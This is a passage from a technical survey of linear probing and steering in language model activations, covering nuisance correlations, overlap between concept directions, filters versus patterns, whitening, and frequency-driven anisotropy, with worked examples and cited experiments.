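*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a general version of this in Lemma 3.1. The lemma assumes that the activation splits into two blocks of coordinates, one that responds to the concept and one that holds everything else. It also assumes that the concept block alone separates the classes perfectly, and that the other block separates them too among the examples nearest the boundary of the best concept-only classifier. If the activations are also centered on zero, the max-margin classifier must still give some weight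 to the other block.

The proof starts with the best concept-only direction and tilts it slightly toward the nuisance without changing its length. A tilt by an angle θ multiplies the concept's contribution to each distance by cos θ and adds a nuisance contribution proportional to sin θ. For a small angle, cos θ is barely less than 1, while sin θ grows much faster than cos θ shrinks. In the example, a tilt of 10 degrees changes the mild reviews' distance from 1 to 0.985 + 0.174, or about 1.16. The strong reviews' distance falls from 3 to 2.78, which is still larger than the mild reviews' distance, so the margin increases. Some small tilt always increases the margin, so the concept-only direction can't be the max-margin one.

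The assumption about the nearest examples is fairly easy to satisfy in a language model. "Everything else" fills thousands of coordinates, and if there are more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit any labels. But the lemma doesn't give the size of the unwanted weight, which could be tiny or could fall on random noise that doesn't correspond to any attribute a researcher would name.

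### Data that mislead one method or both

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyzes data in which a strong correlation between the concept and a nuisance feature doesn't tilt the max-margin direction. All examples lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) or (−1, 1). If the nuisance matches the concept in 90 percent of them, the difference of means gives the nuisance 0.8 times the concept's weight. The max-margin direction gives it none, because extra copies of a point don't change which points are nearest the boundary. Kumar and colleagues extended this result.

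Actual probes often fall between these two results. If logistic regression starts with all weights at zero, its first step is along the difference of means, because every example then has equal influence. Later steps undo the tilt very slowly. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyze, the nuisance weight in this example levels off at about 1.1 while the concept weight grows with the logarithm of training time. The nuisance-to-concept ratio falls from 0.8 at the start to about 0.17 after 1,000 units of time, and is still 0.08 after a million. A strong penalty on large weights also leaves the probe near the difference of means by keeping the weights close to zero.

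Logistic regression and a difference of means can both fail on the same data. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation with 1,000 training examples. One coordinate (1 or −1) gave the correct label every time, a second was ten times as large and matched the label in 90 percent of the examples, and another 298 held random noise. Logistic regression reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data. Its accuracy fell below 40 percent on data where the second coordinate matched the label only 10 percent of the time, although the first still gave the correct label every time. A difference of means would do even worse, with a nuisance sensitivity of 10² × 0.8, or 80.

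The classifier used the large coordinate to fit the roughly 900 examples where that coordinate matched the label, and used noise to fit the other 100 or so. The noise was useless on new data, where accuracy was about 90 percent when the large coordinate matched the label and 30 percent when it didn't. Training favored this solution because a coordinate ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score.

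Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this preference is general. Along directions in which the activations vary widely, a probe can use smaller weights to have the same effect on the scores, so a penalty on squared weights favors those directions. To test whether this causes errors in practice, they used whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. On a set of bird photos in which species correlates with background, whitening raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction. High variance explains part of the problem in images, but it doesn't seem to explain this well-known case in text. Holstege and colleagues suggest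 that negation may not be a high-variance feature there, and that a probe may need it to do the task.

Measuring how much a probe relies on nuisances is harder when nobody has planted them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although the second probe's training images did not contain the concept, it detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74 percent across the 148 concepts, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

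Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that accompany the concept. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they chose the misclassified images for scoring high along the first probe's direction. The second probe would therefore partly recover that direction even if the first had detected only the concept. The experiment does show that a probe can reach fairly high accuracy without training on any true examples of its concept.

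### Klein's experiment with edited texts

Klein measured nuisance sensitivity directly, by changing the nuisance in real texts and checking how far the score moved. The experiment had four settings.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Verdict on the service | Verdict on the food | A person rewrites only the opinion of the food |
| Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | "She" becomes "he", and the first name changes to match |
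| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | "Doesn't work" becomes "fails" |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First-person wording | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" |

Klein took activations from two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. At each of seven layers, Klein computed a difference of means, five logistic regressions with different penalties, and four directions from partial least squares, which builds a direction from a few components that vary with the label. This gave 70 standard directions, which Klein calls extractors, for each model and setting. None of them used nuisance labels. Each training sample had 2,000 texts, selected so that ρ was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

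Nuisance sensitivity was the average change in score after an edit, divided by the score gap between the target's two classes in balanced data. A positive value means the score moved in the direction expected from the training correlation. For example, a service score with positive sensitivity rises when an edit turns criticism of the food into praise. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved scores by 1 to 6 percent of the gap, so changing words alone can't explain larger shifts.

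At ρ = 0.9, nine of Qwen's directions for restaurant service were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one (AUROC 0.966). Their nuisance sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so even with the least sensitive direction, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score more than halfway to the other class. For the biographies, 65 directions were statistically equivalent to the best one (AUROC 0.998), and their sensitivity to gender ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. Gemma's ranges were 0.25 to 0.63 for restaurants and 0.11 to 0.33 for biographies.

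Accuracy did not reliably predict which directions were cleaner. The rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity at ρ = 0.9 ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model. Checking that a score responds to its target did not help either. When people rewrote the verdict on the service, all of the most accurate service scores moved by 84 to 119 percent of the gap, regardless of how sensitive they were to food.

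The consequences are clearest in texts that have either the target or the nuisance but not both. When Klein compared reviews that praised only the service with reviews that praised only the food, Qwen's most accurate service scores had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.69. Another test used toxicity in online comments as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. The best scores had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on data with the training correlation. But the most accurate scores ranked a toxic comment that mentioned neither group above a harmless comment that mentioned one of them only 29 to 43 percent of the time. Klein left this test out of the main results because most of the edits were poor, but these rankings don't depend on edits.

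Klein created the 90 percent correlation by choosing which texts to include. But someone who trained a probe on an ordinary sample of the original biographies would get a similar correlation, because 85 percent of the surgeons in them are men and 91 percent of the nurses are women.

### First-person wording and negation

In Amazon reviews generally, negation is correlated with negative sentiment, but first-person wording isn't. If probes relied on a nuisance feature because it naturally correlates with the target, they should rely on negation and ignore first-person wording.

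At ρ = 0.9, first-person edits typically shifted the scores at least twice as far as negation edits, but this exaggerates the difference because the two edits start from different baselines. After balanced training, removing a negation tended to raise the negative-sentiment score slightly, probably because a change such as "not good" to "bad" makes the criticism sharper. The measured sensitivity to negation is therefore below zero before any correlation is added. Compared with balanced training, the correlated examples raised sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person wording and by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation.

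The probes therefore picked up an arbitrary correlation from their training examples at least as readily as a natural one. The next table gives the nuisance sensitivity of Qwen's most accurate directions, those with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best. This standard is looser than statistical equivalence, so some of the ranges at ρ = 0.9 are wider than those above.

| Setting | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
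|---|---|---|---|
| Service, with food edited | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Occupation, with gender edited | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Sentiment, with negation edited | −0.06 to 0 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, with first person edited | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

The formula for the difference of means predicts that sensitivity doubles between ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9, but in three of the four settings, the top of the range at least tripled. The Fisher formula allows for such a jump. With σ² = 0.1, for example, the nuisance weight rises from 0.13 to 0.42, because a nuisance that nearly always matches the target varies less within each class. The comparison is rough because the most accurate directions differ between the two values of ρ.

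Individual scores still moved after balanced training. In the restaurant reviews, Qwen's typical net shift was 0.07, but the typical size of a shift, ignoring its sign, was 0.25. Placebo edits moved scores by 0.06, although they also changed less of the text. Some of the remaining sensitivity to food comes from an overlap between the food and service directions, which balancing the examples can't remove.

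The edits are the weakest part of the study. Language models wrote all of them except those for the restaurant reviews, and Klein kept an edit only if two language-model judges both found that the target had not changed. The judges often disagreed, mostly because one was much stricter. Where human labels were available, filtering raised the share of correct edits from 83 to 94 percent, but it also removed half of the correct ones. It left only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits. With all 210, the range for Qwen at ρ = 0.9 would be 0.61 to 1.15 instead of 0.46 to 0.89, so the exact sizes in that setting are uncertain.

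Two further language models reviewed a sample of the negation edits that had passed the filter and judged that 12 to 22 percent had changed the opinion or a fact, or had garbled the text, compared with 2 to 14 percent of first-person edits. The contrast between the two nuisances still holds, because the experiment used the same flawed edits at every value of ρ, so they can't explain why sensitivity rose with the correlation.

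Klein tested only two models, both from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger or newer models is unknown. The experiment also examined only one nuisance variable at a time. A set of reviews balanced for negation can still be unbalanced for length or product type, and a score could depend heavily on either without any of these edits revealing it.

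## Can the geometry mislead when the examples are balanced?

Balancing the examples removes the correlation between the target and the nuisance, but a direction can still respond to both if the language model represents them similarly. For instance, praise for the service and praise for the food may shift an activation in nearly the same direction. Adjusting for the covariance can correct much of this, but the corrected weights are easy to misread.

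### The effect of overlap

The earlier calculations assumed that the unit vectors u and v, along which the target and the nuisance move activations, are orthogonal. Suppose instead that their cosine is c, the overlap. The difference of means is still u + kv, where k = 2ρ − 1 is 0 for balanced examples and 0.8 at ρ = 0.9. Its score now changes by these amounts:

Changing only the nuisance: (u + kv) · v = c + k

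Changing only the target: (u + kv) · u = 1 + kc

The nuisance sensitivity is the ratio of the two:

(c + k) / (1 + kc)

With balanced examples, the ratio equals the overlap, c. When c is 0.7, rewriting a review's verdict on the food moves the service score 70 percent as far as rewriting the verdict on the service. The difference of means exactly recovers u, the direction in which the target moves activations, but the nuisance moves them partly the same way. If the nuisance moves activations b times as far as the target does, the ratio becomes bc, which can exceed 1.

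AUROC does little to reveal this problem. With c = 0.7 and a noise variance of 0.01 in each coordinate, this difference of means has an AUROC of 0.996, even on balanced test data.

### What covariance adjustment can fix

The Fisher discriminant does better. In balanced data, the nuisance is present in half of the examples of each class, which adds a variance of 0.25 along v to the noise variance σ². The discriminant is then, up to scale,

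w = u − gcv, where g = 0.25 / (0.25 + σ²)

The discriminant subtracts part of the nuisance direction from the target direction. Its nuisance sensitivity is c(1 − g) / (1 − gc²). With c = 0.7 and σ² = 0.25, g is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 0.35 / 0.755, or 0.46. Reducing σ² to 0.01 raises g to 0.96 and lowers the sensitivity to 0.05. The same calculation for correlated examples gives the other rows of this table.

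| Examples | Overlap c | Difference of means | Fisher, σ² = 0.25 | Fisher, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (k = 0) | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| ρ = 0.9 (k = 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| ρ = 0.9 (k = 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Noise limits the correction because removing the nuisance also weakens the target's signal. The direction u − cv is orthogonal to v, so it doesn't respond to the nuisance. But at c = 0.7, it responds to the target only 71 percent as strongly as u does, relative to its length. This loss matters little when the noise is low, but when the noise is high, the discriminant predicts better by keeping more of the target's signal, along with some of the nuisance.

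Klein tested the effect of overlap on simulated activations with balanced training examples. Across the overlaps tested, the standard methods' nuisance sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03. Trained probes did no better than the difference of means, as expected given the heavy noise in the simulation.

The food and service directions also overlap heavily in real restaurant reviews. To measure the overlap, Klein found the direction that separates good from bad food among reviews with the same verdict on the service, so that a correlation between the two verdicts could not affect the result. This direction's cosine with the service direction was between 0.65 and 0.83. Klein used this geometry to predict how sensitive a balanced difference of means would be to food, with an average error of 0.11.

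Klein's most accurate service scores were much less sensitive than that, with a maximum of 0.28 for Qwen after balancing. This fits the low-noise column of the table, since service is easier to read from these activations than the target was in the simulation. So how much of the overlap ends up in the score depends on the method.

### Filters and patterns

Adjusting for covariance can also mislead, because a probe can give a large weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the concept. Neuroscientists encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains it for brain recordings, where each coordinate is a channel such as an electrode.

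In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal. The weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, even though the second channel contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Their second example has numbers we can follow. The average recording is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only channel 1 differs between them. Within each condition, channel 1 has a variance of 1.02, channel 2 has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The inverse of this covariance matrix is

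(1 / 0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying it by the difference of means, (3, 0), gives (7.1, 14.3), which is proportional to (1, 2). The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

The negative covariance explains why. When noise pushes channel 1 up, it tends to push channel 2 down, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise. The variance of the combined score is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, compared with 1.02 for channel 1 alone. The distance between the two conditions is 3 either way, so AUROC rises from 0.982 to 0.999.

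Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the way the signal shows up in the channels a pattern. Here the filter, which is the right vector for reading the signal, is (1, 2), and the pattern is (1, 0). To get the pattern from the filter, they multiply the filter by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives the covariance of each channel with the score. In this example, the within-condition matrix is enough. The product is (1.02 − 2 × 0.30, −0.30 + 2 × 0.15) = (0.42, 0), which is proportional to the pattern.

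The same thing happens in a language model. In the low-noise case above, the Fisher direction is u − 0.67v. Its large weight on v makes it nearly insensitive to the nuisance, though that weight could be mistaken for contamination. The Fisher direction also points about 42 degrees away from u, the direction in which the target moves activations. So a low cosine between a probe and a difference of means is not evidence that either is wrong.

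Converting a filter to a pattern doesn't correct for biased examples, however. As Sadeghi and Becker note, the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is the difference of means. If the food and service verdicts match in 90 percent of the reviews, the pattern is u + 0.8v, which still has all of the tilt that the correlation caused. The conversion shows what varies with the score in the dataset, and that may include the nuisance.

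### The best probe and the best push

The distinction matters in practice because researchers often take a direction they found for reading a concept and use it for steering, which means adding it to activations while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker, who found that the best direction for one use is rarely the best for the other, compared a series of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means Δμ, using the formula

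w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Σ is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ adjusts strongly for the covariance. As λ grows, the adjustment fades and w turns toward the difference of means. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance of a coordinate, because the scale of activations differs enormously between models.

The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The truthfulness directions came from true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and their steering effect was the shift in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one. The sentiment directions came from Yelp reviews, and their steering effect was the shift toward positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

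A fair comparison also needs a limit on how strongly each direction changes the model's activations, because any direction can have a large effect if the change is big enough to disrupt the model. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, which they measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

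Probing worked best near λ = τ, where its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering was strongest much closer to the difference of means, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. When the test was repeated at ten depths in each model, steering again worked best closer to the difference of means than probing did in the 59 of 60 combinations mentioned earlier, although the best ranges for steering and probing overlapped in four of these.

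When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short sentiment prompts for the probe and for steering, the direction at λ = τ had only 22 to 54 percent of the effect of the difference of means. Sentiment had at first looked like an exception, because the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means. In that comparison, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24.

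The distinction between filters and patterns explains much of this. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, most of a push along a probe at a wide angle to it has no effect. Near λ = τ, the cosine between them was only 0.25 to 0.46. Pushes along the probes disturbed unrelated text less, so they could be 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, but that did not make up for the angle. A prediction based on the cosine and the usable push size closely followed the measured effects as λ changed (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). It predicted their size less well, especially in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ had 64 percent of the effect of the difference of means on truthfulness instead of the predicted 33 percent.

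These results suggest that successful steering is poor evidence that a direction measures only one concept. The difference of means steers well, but it includes the whole overlap between concepts. If steering along it makes a model praise the service more, the model may well start praising the food too. The results cover only two concepts in three models, and a direction with few side effects on Wikipedia sentences could still disrupt the task itself.

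### Too many features for the space

Directions may overlap because the model has too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so at most 3,584 directions can be mutually orthogonal, and a language model probably has to represent many more features than that. Researchers use the term superposition for storing more features than there are dimensions, with some interference between them.

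*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an example with three features in a plane, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so the score along the first is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, where each f is the strength of one feature. If only the second feature is present, the score for the first is negative. When features are never negative, a network can set such values to zero and recover the correct answer. A projection score doesn't include this step, so the interference remains. If all three features are equally strong, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish this from all three being absent.

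But lack of room doesn't come close to explaining a cosine of 0.65. The survey cites the Welch bound, according to which the largest overlap among d unit vectors in m dimensions must be at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

This never exceeds 1/√m, or 0.017 for 3,584 dimensions, however large d becomes. Many small overlaps can still add up. If 100 other features are present at full strength and each has an overlap of 0.017 with random sign, their combined effect on a score is typically 0.17. That makes the score noisy, but no single feature would show up as a strong nuisance. An overlap forty times larger than necessary needs a different explanation.

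### Features that occur together

Training may give two features similar directions because they often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in an autoencoder, a much simpler network than a language model. An autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. In this case, each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, and the network compressed it into a few hundred numbers.

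If two words always appear together, a network can store them separately, using two dimensions and two vectors of length 1, or it can give both words the same direction, with a length of 0.71 each. The network reconstructs each word by summing the dot products between that word's vector and the vectors of all the words present. With a shared direction, each word contributes 0.5 to its own reconstruction and 0.5 to the other's, so both are reconstructed perfectly when they appear together. This takes one dimension and half the total squared weight. But if one word appears alone, the network outputs 0.5 for both.

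Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that favors solutions with smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words when they compressed the input strongly, to 200 numbers. The clusters faded at 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay. "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December", and the names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, an arrangement that matched how often they occurred together in the text.

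The network came to depend on these overlaps, which a researcher would call a nuisance. It could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input. It did much better in real passages, because the surnames of the band members contributed to the score for "Beatles". In 81 percent of the passages that contained the word, the network reconstructed it better than when it appeared alone.

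Co-occurrence doesn't always have this effect. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, features that often appear together may instead need well-separated directions, depending on what the network is trained to do. Prieto and colleagues found that the overlap between months disappeared when the network had enough room, while the overlap between Roman numerals lasted longer. These networks also ignore word order, so the results show a mechanism that language models could share, but not that they do share it.

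Overlap can also arise without any co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so neighboring cities occurred together no more often than distant ones. The network still arranged the cities as a map, and a linear probe predicted the positions of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The network represented nearby cities similarly because they had similar coordinates, which it needed for its task.

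Both explanations fit the restaurant reviews, and Klein's cosines can't distinguish between them. In Klein's original data, about three quarters of the reviews have matching verdicts on food and service, so a model may have learned to treat one as evidence for the other. But the two directions may also share a component for general approval, since praise for food and praise for service are both praise. If that component made up 70 percent of the squared length of each direction, and the rest were unrelated, their cosine would be 0.7 even if the verdicts were independent in the training text. In that case, it is debatable whether the direction is confounded or whether "positive about the service" simply includes being positive.

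### Choosing a way to measure angles

A cosine also depends on the scale of the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if we double the first coordinate they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general point that the overlap between features in superposition depends on the chosen measure of angle as well as on the number of features. Rescaling the coordinates this way would change the scores from a difference of means but not those from the Fisher discriminant.

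Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a principled choice in 2024, which they called the causal inner product. It is based on the model's unembedding vectors. There is one for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes the probability of a token from the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final activation. As Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, write it, the causal inner product of two vectors a and b is

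aᵀΣ⁻¹b

where Σ is now the covariance of the unembedding vectors. This is the same as whitening the space according to these vectors and then taking an ordinary dot product.

The aim is to make two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. If this worked, researchers could distinguish real relationships between concepts from artifacts of scale. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it this way, treating values near zero as a sign that two concepts are separable and larger values as a sign that they are still associated.

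Nearly everything looks orthogonal after whitening. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the code from a follow-up study by Park's group, which had found orthogonal directions for hierarchies such as animals and mammals in Gemma-2B. It replaced the animals first with emotion words and then with arbitrary categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both gave much the same orthogonality, as did an unembedding matrix of random numbers.

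The result for emotions is the most awkward. Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should score below zero along the sadness direction, but their scores were spread around zero.

Whitening produces the predicted orthogonality almost by construction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its unembedding vectors exactly orthogonal, and any made-up category would fit the predicted geometry. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly orthogonal. But random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with cosines of only about 0.02. Lee and colleagues agree that this weakens the original claims and add that the finding for hierarchies is largely trivial for the same reason.

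Whitening pushes values toward zero, so a value near zero is weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately. A value well above what random vectors produce would still be informative. Whitening may also be useful for other purposes. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a sparse autoencoder trained on unembedding vectors found no meaningful features without it.

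Acharya and colleagues tested whitening for one such purpose, matching concept directions between languages. They compared alignment with and without whitening in 17 models and four language pairs. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance that had the same variances as the real one but assigned them to random directions. Real whitening beat ordinary alignment in 50.3 percent of the comparisons, and fake whitening did so in 51.0 percent. At least for this task, the directions that are supposed to carry the causal structure worked no better than random ones.

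### Concepts in quiet directions

While examining these covariances, Acharya and colleagues found that in all 17 models, the concepts lay mostly in directions along which the unembedding vectors vary little. They ordered the directions of each space by this variance, then checked how much of each concept direction fell into the high-variance and low-variance parts. The concepts were 27 simple contrasts between words, such as verb forms and translations, and each concept direction was a difference of means from the last layer. Directions from sparse autoencoders and trained probes showed the same tendency in the models where they checked.

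Much of this would happen by chance, because a few directions hold a large share of the variance and even a random vector lies mostly in the others. On the measure that Acharya and colleagues use, where zero means that a vector is spread in proportion to the variance, concepts averaged −0.28 and random vectors of the same length averaged about −0.20. Concepts were further into the low-variance part than random vectors in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Mistral-7B, OLMoE and two small Llama models. The more cautious claim is that, in most models, concepts lie modestly further into the low-variance directions than chance would predict.

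Unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. When Acharya and colleagues subtracted one word's unembedding vector from its counterpart's, the difference favored high-variance directions in all four models they tested. The same concept can therefore look quite different depending on whether a researcher takes its direction from unembedding vectors or from activations.

Even if every known nuisance is balanced, a difference of means has trouble isolating a concept that lies in directions with little variance. Suppose the concept shifts one coordinate by 1, and that coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. A second coordinate is unrelated to the concept and has a standard deviation of 5. With 50 examples in each class, the class averages of the second coordinate will typically differ by 5 × √(2/50) = 1 by chance. The difference of means then gives both coordinates about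 the same weight, and its AUROC on new texts is only 0.56. The Fisher discriminant, fitted to the same examples, reaches an AUROC above 0.99.

Acharya and colleagues measured variance among unembedding vectors, and the high-variance directions among activations may be different. But a similar effect could help explain why the difference of means was so much worse than the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. They found that in Gemma, the difference of means contained a large component that helped with neither probing nor steering.

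## Why does word frequency leak into so many directions?

A model's high-variance directions often carry information about word frequency. "The" accounts for several percent of English text, while most words in a large dictionary occur less than once in a million. A model that predicts words has to learn these differences, and it tends to store them in directions that nearly all its vectors share. Frequency also correlates with many concepts. If the words on a list of praise are more common than those on a list of criticism, a direction built from the two lists will partly measure how common a word is.

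### Measuring anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's vectors to concentrate along a few shared directions. The most common measure is the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors, which is near 0 if they point evenly in all directions and near 1 if they all point almost the same way.

For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, mostly because they share a large first component. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

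Another measure is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their first principal component, the direction with the largest share. In the example, the total is 20 and 18 of it lies along the first coordinate, so the share is 90 percent. Some researchers subtract the mean first, which changes what they measure. In the example, subtracting the mean would make the second coordinate the first principal component, with a share of 100 percent.

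Neither measure shows how many coordinates are responsible. Suppose each vector has 768 coordinates, of which 767 are randomly 1 or −1 and the last is always 30. The average cosine is then 900 / (900 + 767), or 0.54. Without the last coordinate it would be 0.

Ethayarajh (2019) found surprisingly high cosines between words picked at random from different sentences (*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*). In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. BERT and the older ELMo were also anisotropic in every layer above the input. A raw cosine therefore needs a baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words are on average.

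The input embeddings of some current models are much more evenly spread. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.45 for SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.06 for Gemma-3-1B, 0.05 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.02 for Qwen3-32B and 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3. These figures cover only the input, but the anisotropy in GPT-2 was strongest near the output.

In GPT-OSS-120B, the shared component is a small part of each embedding. Shravan nevertheless describes the model as an extreme case because its mean embedding has a length of 22, about 60 times that of any other model on the list except SmolLM2. That length depends on the scale of the embeddings, which must be roughly 100 units long given their average cosine of 0.05 (22/√0.05, if they have similar lengths).

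### How skewed word counts create a shared direction

The usual explanation starts with the unembedding vectors, whose dot products with the final activation h determine the probability of each token. After each prediction, training adjusts the unembedding vector w of every token in the vocabulary:

change in w = η(y − p)h

Here p is the probability the model gave the token, y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others, and η is a small step size. The update moves the correct token's vector toward h and every other token's vector away from it.

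Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and starts by giving each the same probability, and a rare token comes next once in a million positions. If the probabilities stayed the same, one of those positions would pull the token's vector toward an activation with a weight of almost 1. The other 999,999 would each push it away from an activation with a weight of 1/50,000, for a total weight of about 20.

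If the activations have a common mean, these pushes add up in the direction opposite to it. They would mostly cancel if the activations pointed evenly in all directions. Every rare token receives nearly the same pushes, whatever it means, so rare tokens drift in the same direction. The drift slows as their predicted probabilities fall, and it levels off when the model predicts each token about as often as it occurs.

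The activations also move away from the cluster of rare tokens, which can lower the probability of all those tokens at once. This strengthens the common mean, which makes later pushes even more alike.

If this account is right, keeping the vectors of rare tokens fixed during training should prevent much of the anisotropy. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing only these vectors reduced anisotropy across the whole vocabulary, including common tokens. The study traces most of the anisotropy to the part of the update that pushes rare tokens away from activations whose correct next token is more common.

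A formula used by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, shows why frequency would remain in the vectors of a well-trained model. The score of a token in a given context is approximately

h · w ≈ PMI + log p(token) + a constant for the context

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often the token and the context occur together than they would by chance. The second term depends only on the token's frequency. A token that makes up 1 percent of the text and one that makes up a millionth of it differ by ln(10,000), or 9.2, in this term. A model can produce this difference simply by giving all activations a similar component along one direction and ordering the unembedding vectors along it by log frequency.

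Li and colleagues found that BERT's word embeddings vary with word frequency. The embeddings of the 100 most common words had an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group. The average distance to a word's three nearest neighbors rose from 0.77 to 1.30 between the same groups. Pairs of words that are equally close in meaning can therefore be different distances apart, depending on how common the words are.

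### Outlier dimensions

Some of this frequency information is concentrated in a few outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with far larger values than the rest. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) switched them off by setting 48 of the model's 110 million parameters to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, the set of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. Switching off two random coordinates left accuracy at 84.5 percent.

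In both coordinates, activation size correlated with how often the token had occurred in BERT's training text. For coordinate 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where switching it off also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, it was highest in the early layers. The outliers also affected attention. In a sentence pair that Puccetti and colleagues examined, many of BERT's attention modules normally concentrated on a few tokens, a pattern that usually involves punctuation and special markers. Switching off the outliers removed this pattern.

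Newer models use outlier dimensions to predict common words. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and had them predict the next token. They counted a coordinate of the last layer as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1 percent of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers out of several thousand coordinates.

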